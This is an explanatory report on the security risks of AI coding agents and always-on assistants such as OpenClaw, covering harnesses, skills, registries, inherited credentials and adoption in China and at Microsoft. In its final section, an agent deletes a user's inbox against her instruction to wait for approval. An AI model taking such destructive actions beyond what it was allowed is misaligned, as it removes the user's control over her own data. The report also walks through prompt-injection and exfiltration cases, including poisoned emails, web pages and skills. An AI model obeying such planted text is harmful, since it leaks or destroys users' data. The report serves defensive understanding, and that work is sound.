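# Security risks of third-party AI agents with access to developers' machines and accounts

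## What agent tools with device access are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with little or no human input between steps. Since 2025, many software developers have installed agents that other people wrote and let them run commands, read files and use their online accounts. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work mostly in a terminal, the text window where a developer types commands. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that its user reaches through chat apps. All four accept add-ons, meaning anything a user installs to extend an agent.

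### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions. Anthropic describes Claude Code as a harness that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. People often call the model and harness together an agent. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka distinguishes the "agent", which is the decision-making loop, from the "harness", which is the scaffold around it, but admits to using the two terms more or less interchangeably.

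*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the loop in detail. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, a note on the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model may request a tool, for example a command to run and the folder to run it in. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user instead of a tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

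In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file of authentication code, and Claude Code goes through the loop four times to do it.

| Pass | What the agent reads | What it runs | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The test output, with three failures | The project's test command | Nothing, unless the tests themselves write files |
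| 2 | The source file and its test file | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | The new test output, with all three tests passing | The test command again | The source file |
| 4 | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing; the model reports that it has fixed the bug |

The developer named one file and a goal, and the model picked the command, the second file and the edit. Even in this harmless case, the test command runs the project's code under the developer's user account. If the project had come from a stranger, the stranger's code would have run in the first pass, before the model had read any of it. The contents of both files also went to the model provider, because the model can only work on text that is in the prompt.

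A harness can refuse a tool call if the user has blocked the tool or declines when the harness asks for approval. The model receives the refusal as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Coding agents and always-on assistants

A coding agent normally starts when a developer launches it inside a project folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can then use the files in that folder, files elsewhere with the user's permission, the project's version history, and any command the user could type. The extent of this access depends on what the user's own account can reach. The developer is often at the keyboard and can interrupt. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the developer can undo the edit. Undo covers only files, so it cannot reverse a change to a remote database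 or recall a published release.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under another name, and the project took its present name at the end of January 2026. The agent runs continuously, on the user's own computer or on a server. It takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal or iMessage, and can also start jobs on a schedule. It can begin work while nobody is watching, and other people may be able to write in the channels it takes requests from. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, therefore count outside senders and participants in public channels among the possible attackers.

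The two kinds overlap. Developers can reach Claude Code through Slack or run it in an automated build system, where it behaves much more like an unattended service. OpenClaw can also write code. The most important factors for security are probably who can start a job and whether anyone is there to stop it.

### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a long-running process that receives messages and passes them to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway per machine holds all the chat connections. It also accepts connections from control programs (a Mac app, a command-line tool and a web page). By default it listens on an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. A new device needs the owner's approval before it can connect, but for convenience the gateway can automatically approve direct connections from its own machine,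 on the assumption that anything connecting locally can be trusted.

When a message comes in, the gateway matches it to a session, a continuing conversation with its own history. The harness then puts skills and context files into the prompt, queries the model, runs the tools that the model requests, and sends a reply (OpenClaw, *Agent loop*). This is the same cycle as in Codex, except that the user communicates through a chat app. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the user chooses a supplier. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the options. Two otherwise identical installations may therefore react differently to the same text.

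The tools let the model act on files, a web browser, the command line and the chat channels. Jin and colleagues argue that mistakes become harmful at this layer, because a misreading that would have produced a wrong answer in a chatbot can lead an agent to delete a file or send a message.

Memory consists of ordinary text files, so an owner can read everything the agent has stored. OpenClaw's documentation describes one file for the user's preferences and another for long-term facts and decisions, both of which the harness loads at the start of a session, along with dated daily notes. A background process selects material from the daily notes for the long-term file and is designed to leave out anything from an untrusted source. If a bad instruction does get into the long-term file, it can return in session after session. The documentation also warns that memory may record that an action needs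 approval but does not enforce that requirement.

A skill is a folder that tells an agent how to do a task. It contains written instructions, in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The harness adds each skill's name, description and location to the prompt to show the model which skills are available. According to the April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skills*, a skill in the user's workspace overrides one with the same name that shipped with OpenClaw. Downloads from the public catalogue normally go into the workspace too, so a stranger's skill can override a bundled one.

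The remaining part is the connected device, which OpenClaw calls a "node". OpenClaw's *Nodes* defines it as a companion phone or computer that offers some of its functions to the gateway, including the camera, notifications and system commands. Nodes can also offer screen recording and location. If the owner permits it, an agent on a Linux server can run commands on a Mac in another room.

All these parts assume that the people sharing a gateway trust each other. OpenClaw's security guidance calls for one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or one such team. The developers state that the software does not protect hostile users of a shared agent from one another, and they advise such users to run separate gateways with separate credentials.

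### Whom the user trusts

Someone who installs an agent relies on several outside parties. The model provider receives everything in the prompt, and its model picks each action. The harness maker decides which actions run, which need the user's consent, and what the next update contains. Anthropic fills both roles for Claude Code. OpenAI usually does for Codex too, although Bolin notes that users can point Codex at another provider's server. OpenClaw users depend on the project's maintainers for the harness and on a separate company for the model.

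Add-on developers are a larger and more anonymous group. They supply MCP servers as well as skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that lets one server work with many agents. In Bolin's example, a weather service's tool appears in the same list as the tool that runs commands. MCP servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a conversation, so the model may later receive a different set from the one the user reviewed at installation.

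An extension is an add-on for an editor or browser. Editor extensions run as code inside the editor, and some extensions, including one version of Codex, are themselves agents. OpenClaw lets plugins run code at certain points in the agent's loop, called hooks, where they can add text to the model's standing instructions or alter a tool call before it runs. Unlike a text-only skill, a plugin can act without going through the model.

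Users and agents often install add-ons from a registry, which is a public catalogue. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. Its operator decides who may publish, what checks a submission must pass and how quickly a bad one is removed. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, considers ClawHub a critical link in the supply chain because skills have broad access to the machines they are installed on. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of threat, but OpenClaw's own developers also advise users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

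A supply-chain attack reaches users through software, an update or a service they already trust. The attacker does not need to break into each victim's computer, because the victims install the harmful code themselves or receive it with an update.

### Two differences from ordinary software

Most of this would also apply to a code editor with a plugin catalogue. The risks particular to agents come largely from two properties that ordinary programs lack.

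An agent's model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Its prompt holds the maker's instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands, one after another. A conventional program keeps its code separate from the data it processes, so a spreadsheet program that opens a file containing the words "delete all rows" simply displays them. Bolin explains that Codex labels the messages in its initial prompt with roles, such as developer or user, that indicate how much weight the model should give them, and labels tool output as tool output. These labels influence how the model interprets the text, but they do not stop it from acting on a sentence it finds in a file.

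Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose other parts of the agent's context. The user did not choose to trust whoever wrote the page, and may not even know it exists if the agent found it through a search.

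The single stream also has a less obvious drawback. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job approaches that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a developer begins with "do not touch the production settings", that restriction could drop out of the prompt some hours later, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a project file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness supplies again with every request.

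The other difference is that the program chooses its steps while it is running. A reviewer can read a conventional script and list, at least in principle, the files it will open and the commands it will run. No such list could be made in advance for the authentication job above, because the model decided what to edit after seeing the test output, and different output would have led to different edits. Anthropic presents this as the point of the tool, since the user can state a goal and leave the details to the model. But it also means that a reviewer can't tell from the harness's code what the agent will do in a given run. Combined with the single stream of text, it lets a sentence in a file that the agent reads in one pass determine the command it runs in the next.

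A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can use. The operating system or a container (a sealed-off space for running a program) enforces these limits. They hold regardless of what the model has read, but apply only to the parts of the agent that run inside the sandbox. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers the command tool that Codex itself provides, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to supply their own safeguards.

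Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The authentication job required permission to read two files, change one of them and run one test command. Subject to its approval settings, Claude Code could run any command the developer could. A developer could have written the narrower list only after the job was done, because nobody knew which files the model would need until it had read the test failures.

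## How the tools spread among developers, and who restricted them

OpenClaw began as Warelay, a program for relaying WhatsApp messages, which Steinberger published on November 24, 2025. He renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot on January 2, 2026. On January 27 he changed the name to Moltbot because Anthropic's lawyers had objected to the resemblance to Claude, and on January 30 he settled on OpenClaw, the project's fifth name in under ten weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, traced the names through the project's history.

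### From one programmer to a foundation

In the post announcing the final name, OpenClaw's creator reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, and 2 million visitors in one week. By March 2 the project had 247,000 stars, and other GitHub users had made 47,700 copies of the code. Some of the publicity came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened around the time the project was renamed Moltbot. Many people probably first heard of OpenClaw through Moltbook, but the project had reached 100,000 stars within days of Moltbook's opening, which suggests that interest was already building.

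Steinberger wrote in the same post that the project had grown too big for him to maintain alone. Two weeks later he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Steinberger wrote on his own site that OpenAI already sponsored the project.

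The foundation opened in July as an American non-profit with the project's first full-time staff. OpenClaw's launch post names the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major donor, and says Tencent supplies full-time maintainers for security and for ClawHub. The foundation presents itself as neutral toward all model makers, but OpenAI helps fund it and also employs Steinberger, who leads a team there and still makes the project's technical decisions.

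OpenClaw's developers shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, according to the project's post on version 2.0. A user who installed every release took in new code faster than anyone could reasonably have reviewed it. The developers then released nothing for nearly seven weeks, until version 2.0 came out on August 30. It included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, 569 of them first-time contributors. The new version made installation simpler but left the sandbox off by default.

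Xiong and Zhang (2026), outside researchers at Monash University in Australia, studied the project and its registry in *After the Party*. They counted 2,151 commits (recorded code changes) in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June, and concluded that the surge had passed its peak. The fall in June may have been temporary, because the project's developers say that work sped up during the weeks without a release and that version 2.0 contained about half of all the pull requests they had ever merged.

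### What drove adoption

OpenClaw's users could message it from anywhere through WhatsApp or Telegram, without learning a new program. The January announcement advertised this, along with the fact that the agent runs on the user's own machine, with the user's own keys and data, instead of on a company's servers. This creates a security risk, because a personal laptop usually holds files and logged-in accounts that have nothing to do with the task.

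OpenClaw is free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. This removed one obstacle to trying it, although users may still have to pay for a model. The licence mattered even more to companies that wanted their own version. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) lists Baidu and JD.com among the Chinese firms that introduced one. (The lobster is OpenClaw's mascot.) The chip maker NVIDIA packaged OpenClaw with its own models and a secured runtime as NemoClaw. A security fix in the original does not reach users of such versions until the company behind them adopts it.

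Much of the tools' publicity came from demonstrations on social media. In an article about its own work with OpenClaw, Microsoft wrote that demos were "seemingly everywhere" early in 2026 and that many were little more than party tricks, such as an agent ordering a pizza. People post the runs that worked, and a viewer of the pizza video can't tell which accounts and payment details the owner gave the agent.

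It is less clear how much easy installation helped. NemoClaw installs with one command, and the Chinese versions include QClaw, a one-click installation for mobile devices, but both came after the first rush of interest. The developers said installation was the first thing they had to make easier in version 2.0. Setup for first-time users now starts from what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models, and leaves much of the configuration until after the first conversation. A new user can therefore have a working agent before deciding what it should be allowed to do.

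SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) reports that many users have turned OpenClaw into a coding agent, while others use it to organise an inbox or a calendar. So developers were only some of its users, and their share is hard to establish from the published numbers.

### What stars and downloads count

A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add without installing the program, and people rarely remove it when they stop using the program. The 247,000 stars in March therefore measure how many accounts had bookmarked the program, whether or not their owners ever used it.

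The foundation's launch post gives a much larger number, 4.5 million "new claws being born every week", but does not define it. That rate would mean more than 230 million new claws a year, which is hard to believe as a count of people. The figure may include repeated installations, temporary copies on servers, or several agents belonging to one user. The foundation also had an interest in a high figure, because it was announcing partners and donors in the same post.

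One of the few figures for actual use comes from Microsoft, and it is far smaller. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that more than 3,000 of the company's employees were using ClawPilot, an internal desktop program based on OpenClaw, every day by May 1, up from 100 a week earlier. The figure covers one employer's staff, who had their company's support, so it cannot be generalized to all developers.

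ClawHub's own records show more clearly how the supply of skills grew. Xiong and Zhang found that the registry grew from 33,399 listings on March 20, 2026, to 65,175 on June 22. They had to reconstruct the March figure because part of their original copy was lost, but four different ways of identifying a listing all gave growth of about 95%. March was the busiest month, accounting for 26,229 of the listings still visible in June, and March and April together accounted for 63.25%. Growth then slowed from a net gain of about 350 listings a day between March 20 and June 22 to about 130 a day from then until July 14, when the registry held 68,096.

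A listing is not a user either, and many of the skills seem to have attracted little interest. The 65,175 listings had 62,342,228 downloads between them by June 22. Xiong and Zhang found these unevenly spread, with 46.93% going to the top tenth:

| Listings, ranked by downloads | Approximate number | Share of all downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 650 | 21.36% |
| Next 9% | 5,870 | 25.57% |
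| Next 15% | 9,780 | 17.44% |
| Next 25% | 16,290 | 16.84% |
| Bottom half | 32,590 | 18.79% |

A team checking skills for harmful content could cover nearly half of all downloads by reviewing the most popular tenth, about 6,500 skills. The rest of the downloads would still come from almost 59,000 skills that the team had not reviewed. Starting with the most popular skills is sensible, but it would leave many users unprotected, and attackers can inflate a skill's download count to make it look trustworthy.

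Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention, not active use. One person may download a skill several times, on different machines or after an update, and may never run it. The median listing had 515 downloads, yet 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. If hundreds of people had tried a skill, some would probably have reacted, though users of free software often stay silent. Some downloads may also be automated. ClawHub reports installations too, but Xiong and Zhang excluded that count from their analysis because it is too low.

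### Impersonators and the old names

Over four days at the end of January, the project changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. Someone following a guide from the middle of the month would still have searched for Clawdbot. TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* argues that each change gave attackers a chance to pass off fake extensions and skills as genuine.

The clearest case is an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. TechRadar describes it as an imitation of Moltbot, but Eriksen's *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* reports that it was named "ClawdBot Agent". Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells malware detection. Aikido's scanner flagged the extension on January 27, the day the real tool was renamed Moltbot.

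The extension worked as advertised, as an AI assistant with a choice of seven model providers, so users had little reason to suspect it. Each time the editor started on a Windows machine, the extension also downloaded and installed a remote-support program in the background. The program was a genuine commercial product of the kind IT departments use, which security software often allows, but the attackers had configured it to connect to their own server so that they could control the computer. Uninstalling the extension would not have removed the support program, so Eriksen advises victims to remove both and to replace any model access keys they had entered.

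The renaming probably contributed less to this attack than TechRadar's account suggests. Clawdbot's developers had never published an official extension for the editor, and the attackers claimed the name first. Eriksen also dates a security certificate for one of the attackers' servers to January 10, more than two weeks before the change to Moltbot, although they may have obtained it for some other purpose. The name changes did make the fake harder to recognise afterwards, because an extension with an outdated name could pass for one that its developer had not yet renamed.

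Few people seem to have installed the extension. Kumar, in *ClawdBot VS Code Trojan Analysis and OpenClaw Security Risks*, reports 21 installations before Microsoft took it down, but other reports differ, and Kumar also writes for a security company. Cisco Talos' *All gas, no brakes* confirms that Microsoft acted quickly after receiving the report. The safest way for users to check whether an official extension existed would have been to look at the project's own website.

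### China's subsidies and restrictions

On a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers from its cloud unit install OpenClaw on their laptops, Fortune (2026) reported. They included students, retirees and office workers. Unlike a developer who reads the documentation first, these users relied on a stranger for the settings as well as the software, and many would probably have struggled to tell whether the agent was doing something it shouldn't.

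Local governments in China encouraged the rush to adopt OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft support measures on March 7, and Wuxi's high-tech zone followed two days later. *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports up to 2 million yuan per project and 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in seed funding in Shenzhen, and up to 5 million yuan in Wuxi. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026), who writes for the consultancy Sinolytics, counts six districts that issued such drafts within a week, most of them offering free installation and subsidised computing. Cheng notes that the districts were competing with each other, not following national policy.

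The promotion went well beyond start-ups. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission held an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended, according to Reuters' *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. Longgang was also looking for 100 people to test a storage device with OpenClaw preinstalled. Its makers advertised it as a way to keep data on the user's own network. That addresses the worry about exposing data to a cloud company, but it does not stop an agent from following a bad instruction and sending the data out.

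National regulators were meanwhile warning about the agent's access to personal data, Baptista reported on March 9 in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*. As a result, companies had to limit the agent's access to sensitive data, keep auditable logs, and rule out unprotected use in finance and other key industries, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

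Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in early March warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some employees were also not allowed to install it on personal phones connected to the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Both articles carry the same Bloomberg reporting, which relies on unnamed sources, so neither independently confirms the other.

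Bloomberg's sources also said that several organisations had to tell their superiors about any copies already installed, so that someone could check and perhaps remove them. This is indirect evidence of unapproved use at work, since employers who knew where the agent was running would not have needed to ask. The ban on personal phones points to the same problem, because employers can control the software on their own computers but see much less of what staff have on their phones.

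The notices did not stop the local campaigns. KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" with the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI on March 14, three days after Bloomberg's report. Moonshot's engineers installed the agent for free. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "digital employee" for the city's offices, nicknamed "Government Lobster", that runs on a government network behind existing cloud security.

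The two policies conflict less than they seem to. The notices covered office machines in banks and state bodies, where a compromised agent could reach official or financial records, while the subsidies mainly went to companies building products and to the public. But this division left private users with the weakest protection. A bank clerk's employer might check the laptop and remove the software, whereas a retiree who had it installed at a public event would have had to notice any problem alone.

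### Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at an investor conference in early March that he could not launch OpenClaw at Microsoft because that "would be considered Microsoft launching a virus", according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026). In the same answer, he called the software "a fantastic innovation". The virus remark was about what a company with Microsoft's customers could release under its own name, though later accounts often shorten it to Nadella calling OpenClaw a virus.

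Microsoft's employees were already building on OpenClaw. Omar Shahine, a manager who had been using an OpenClaw assistant to run errands for his family, showed it to an internal AI group on February 26. On March 31 he took on a new job bringing OpenClaw to the company's office software. The pilot of ClawPilot also began in March, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft wants to make people addicted to Scout, its new AI assistant*. Nadella made his remark while this work was under way, so Microsoft did not simply reject the tool and later embrace it.

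Microsoft's security staff had not relaxed their position by May. According to GeekWire, the Defender team, which makes the company's security software, told readers to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting access to credentials, and called it unsuitable for "a standard personal or enterprise workstation". A developer who followed that advice would have had to run OpenClaw on a separate machine. At the time, several thousand Microsoft employees were trying out a modified version.

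On June 2 Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, an always-on work assistant built on OpenClaw, for customers in its Frontier early-access programme. Microsoft says Scout has its own identity, whereas an ordinary OpenClaw installation acts through its user's account. The company also says it checks and signs each software package before including it. It treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps access tokens and rules outside it, so that an agent that goes wrong should not be able to change its own limits. Scout is an experimental release, and these descriptions come from Microsoft, which has a strong commercial interest in its wide use. 404 Media quotes an internal strategy document with a plan to "make people addicted" to Scout before adding more functions.

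For now, employees of a customer company cannot download Scout on their own, as they could OpenClaw. The company has to enrol in the Frontier programme, set a policy for its managed devices and opt in, and each user needs a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

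## What an agent can reach with its user's permissions

When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks which user account the program is running under, not who decided to open the file. An agent that a developer starts in the usual way can therefore read and change whatever the developer can. This is inherited authority, the permissions an agent has because it runs under its user's account and holds that user's credentials.

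### Acting as the user

The files on a developer's disk often include credentials for other computers. An SSH key is a file that identifies the user to a remote server, and a cloud token is a string of characters that does the same for a cloud provider. Either one works for any program that presents it. Similarly, after a user logs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in the browser and accepts it in place of the password until it expires. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent using the browser may inherit the user's logged-in sessions for email, a bank or a company's internal network. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, offers little protection because the user has already completed it.

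Other systems treat the agent's actions as the user's. If the agent changes a shared project, colleagues see the user's name on the change unless the harness adds a label. If it writes to someone on WhatsApp, the message comes from the user's account.

By default, an OpenClaw agent with a single trusted owner can run commands on the machine without asking, which its developers describe as intentional. OpenClaw's security guide also includes a restricted configuration, which users have to choose, that blocks the file and command tools and leaves the agent little more than messaging. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) therefore overstates OpenClaw's requirements when it claims that the agent needs passwords, browser cookies and every file on the system to work as designed.

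Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to one email. An agent with broad access can also reach the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, the calendar and local files. Some of that may improve the reply, but the user sees only the finished text and can't tell from it what else the agent read.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of the wrong person long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same folder.

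One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the folder held other sensitive files. The compiler also could not refuse all writes to the folder, because some users might legitimately want output there. Hardy says the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to state which it was using for a given file.

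Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

An agent resembles the compiler because it holds the user's authority and works on text from people who have none. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security software vendor Semgrep, makes this comparison and recommends capabilities for agents as well. The comparison holds only in part, because the compiler's programmers knew which file served which purpose and only needed a way to state it. A model has to work out from the text itself whose request it is handling. Capabilities could keep everything the task does not require out of the agent's reach, but an agent with legitimate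 access to both a private file and an outgoing message could still attach the file to the message at a stranger's request.

The same thing can happen without any trickery if several people share an agent, since each of them can use its files and credentials. OpenClaw's developers write that failures usually happen because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked, not because of a sophisticated attack.

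### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, focuses on data theft and names three conditions that together make it possible: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then use prompt injection, for example in an email, to make the agent send the data out. Willison does not claim that this works every time, because a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions.

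The theft requires untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction to the model, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outward channel delivers it. Removing any one of these should therefore block the theft even if the model fails to recognise malicious instructions, which makes it a firmer defence than training the model to recognise them.

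Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft by June 2025. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by removing the channel that carried data out. They could do this because they controlled the tools in their own products. A user who combines MCP servers from several suppliers has to find and close these channels alone, and some are easy to miss. Loading an image from a web address can send data out, as can clicking a link.

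A single add-on can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read reports that strangers had filed on public projects, read private code, and propose changes that could leak that code. In another case that Willison describes, the security company PromptArmor tested Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the test scenario, a developer wanted help with an integration, and a web page posing as a technical guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the developer's project and send them out through a browser.

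Willison's conditions do not cover attacks that delete files or make harmful changes to source code. The attacker needs only a way to get an instruction to the agent and an agent with permission to delete or edit the files. Blocking the agent from sending data out does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker does not need to receive anything.

Jin and colleagues apply a broader test, the Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. Deletion counts as a change. They judge that OpenClaw has all three properties by design. The rule would permit an agent that reads only its owner's messages to delete its owner's files, so it does not protect against honest mistakes.

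Palo Alto Networks proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. In its example, a malicious instruction inside a forwarded "Good morning" message is still in the agent's memory a week later. An attacker could also split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages for the agent to combine later. The company argues this without citing a test or a known incident.

Memory differs from the other three elements because data theft can succeed without it. However, memory weakens one way of keeping those three apart. A careful user might let the agent browse the web in one session and handle private files in another, so that neither session has all three elements. If the agent saves a sentence from a web page in the first session and loads it in the second, the separation has failed. OpenClaw's filter for its long-term memory file is meant to prevent this, provided it recognises that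 the sentence came from an untrusted source.

### Mail, a shell and a repository token

For example, an agent might help a developer maintain a commercial program. It can read the developer's mail but not send any. It has a shell, which lets it run commands under the developer's account, with ordinary internet access. It also has a token for reading and changing the team's private code repositories. We assume for now that the shell cannot access the token or the mailbox, and that text from outsiders can reach the agent only through mail.

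| Permissions | What becomes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Mail only | The agent can read all stored messages, including those from strangers, but cannot send them anywhere itself. |
| Shell only | The agent can read, change or delete the developer's files and contact any internet address. |
| Token only | The agent can read and change the team's code. |
| Mail and shell | A stranger's email can lead the agent to send out or delete files. The agent can also request a password reset for another service and open the link that arrives by mail. |
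| Mail and token | A stranger's email can lead to a change in the team's code. The agent can also copy private mail into a repository, where colleagues will see it. |
| Shell and token | One mistake can delete work from both the laptop and the shared repository. |
| All three | A stranger's email can lead the agent to write a harmful change, run the tests until they pass, and submit the change under the developer's name. |

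The developer might have approved each permission separately and for a good reason, but permissions can be more dangerous in combination. The password reset is the clearest example. Reading mail changes nothing and contacting a website is routine, but an agent that can do both can get into an account that the developer never connected to it. In *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn of attacks that link several ordinary tools in this way, which a filter examining one step at a time would miss.

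Cutting off the shell's internet access would block the most obvious way for the developer's files to leak. They could still leak through the repository if someone outside the team could read it, so the developer would also have to check who has access to it. An email could still lead the agent to delete the files.

An agent can often read the repository token through the shell, because developers' tools commonly keep such tokens in files that any program under the same account can read. The agent then has the token's permissions, and perhaps those of every other service with a readable key on the machine. Removing the repository tool from the agent's settings would not end this access. The developer would have to move the token somewhere the agent's account cannot read, or replace it with one that permits less.

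Permission to send mail would change the first row completely. A mailbox holds private data and receives text from anyone who knows the address, so an agent that can both read and send mail meets all of Willison's conditions, even without a shell or a token. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox.

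### Credentials on disk

An always-on agent has to reconnect to its services after a restart, possibly at night, without anyone there to type a password. Its credentials must therefore be available to the software while the owner is away. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets or private data. According to the September 2026 version:

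- the main configuration file may contain tokens for the gateway;
- a credentials folder holds the login data for chat services such as WhatsApp;
- database files hold tokens for MCP servers and logins for model providers;
- session transcripts can include pasted passwords, the contents of files and the output of commands.

OpenClaw's developers recommend restricting file access to the owner's account and using full-disk encryption. The file permissions keep out other users of the same computer, and encryption protects a machine stolen while switched off. Neither stops a program already running under the owner's account, because the system gives that program the owner's permissions. The configuration file can refer to some secrets stored elsewhere instead of containing them, which at least keeps them out of the file people are most likely to copy or share.

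Infostealers are malware that collects passwords, session cookies, keys and wallet data. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that sells information about infostealer infections, reported one that had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. They included the configuration with its gateway token, the private key that identifies the victim's device, and files with the agent's instructions and memories. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since 2018.

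Hudson Rock found no part of the malware written specifically for OpenClaw. The company says a general routine, which searched for certain file types and folder names, picked up the agent's files by accident. But it also gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the routine searched for. If that name was included, someone had already added it, and the theft was less accidental than the company suggests.

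Hudson Rock describes a single infection and does not report that anyone used the stolen files. The gateway token would let an attacker connect remotely only if the gateway accepted outside connections, which it does not do by default. The company's warning that the attackers could take over the victim's whole digital identity comes from an automated assessment by its own AI system. Malware of this kind would have looked for the victim's browser passwords even if the computer had no agent.

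Still, an agent makes theft easier because its folder has a predictable name and holds keys that would otherwise be stored separately, along with notes on the owner's habits and plans. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* makes the same point about agents that keep access keys in plain files. After an infection, the owner would have to replace each key at the service that issued it, because deleting the agent does not disable the stolen copies.

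### Damage without an attacker

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw had been deleting her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her explanation. She had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's context window, and her instruction was lost.

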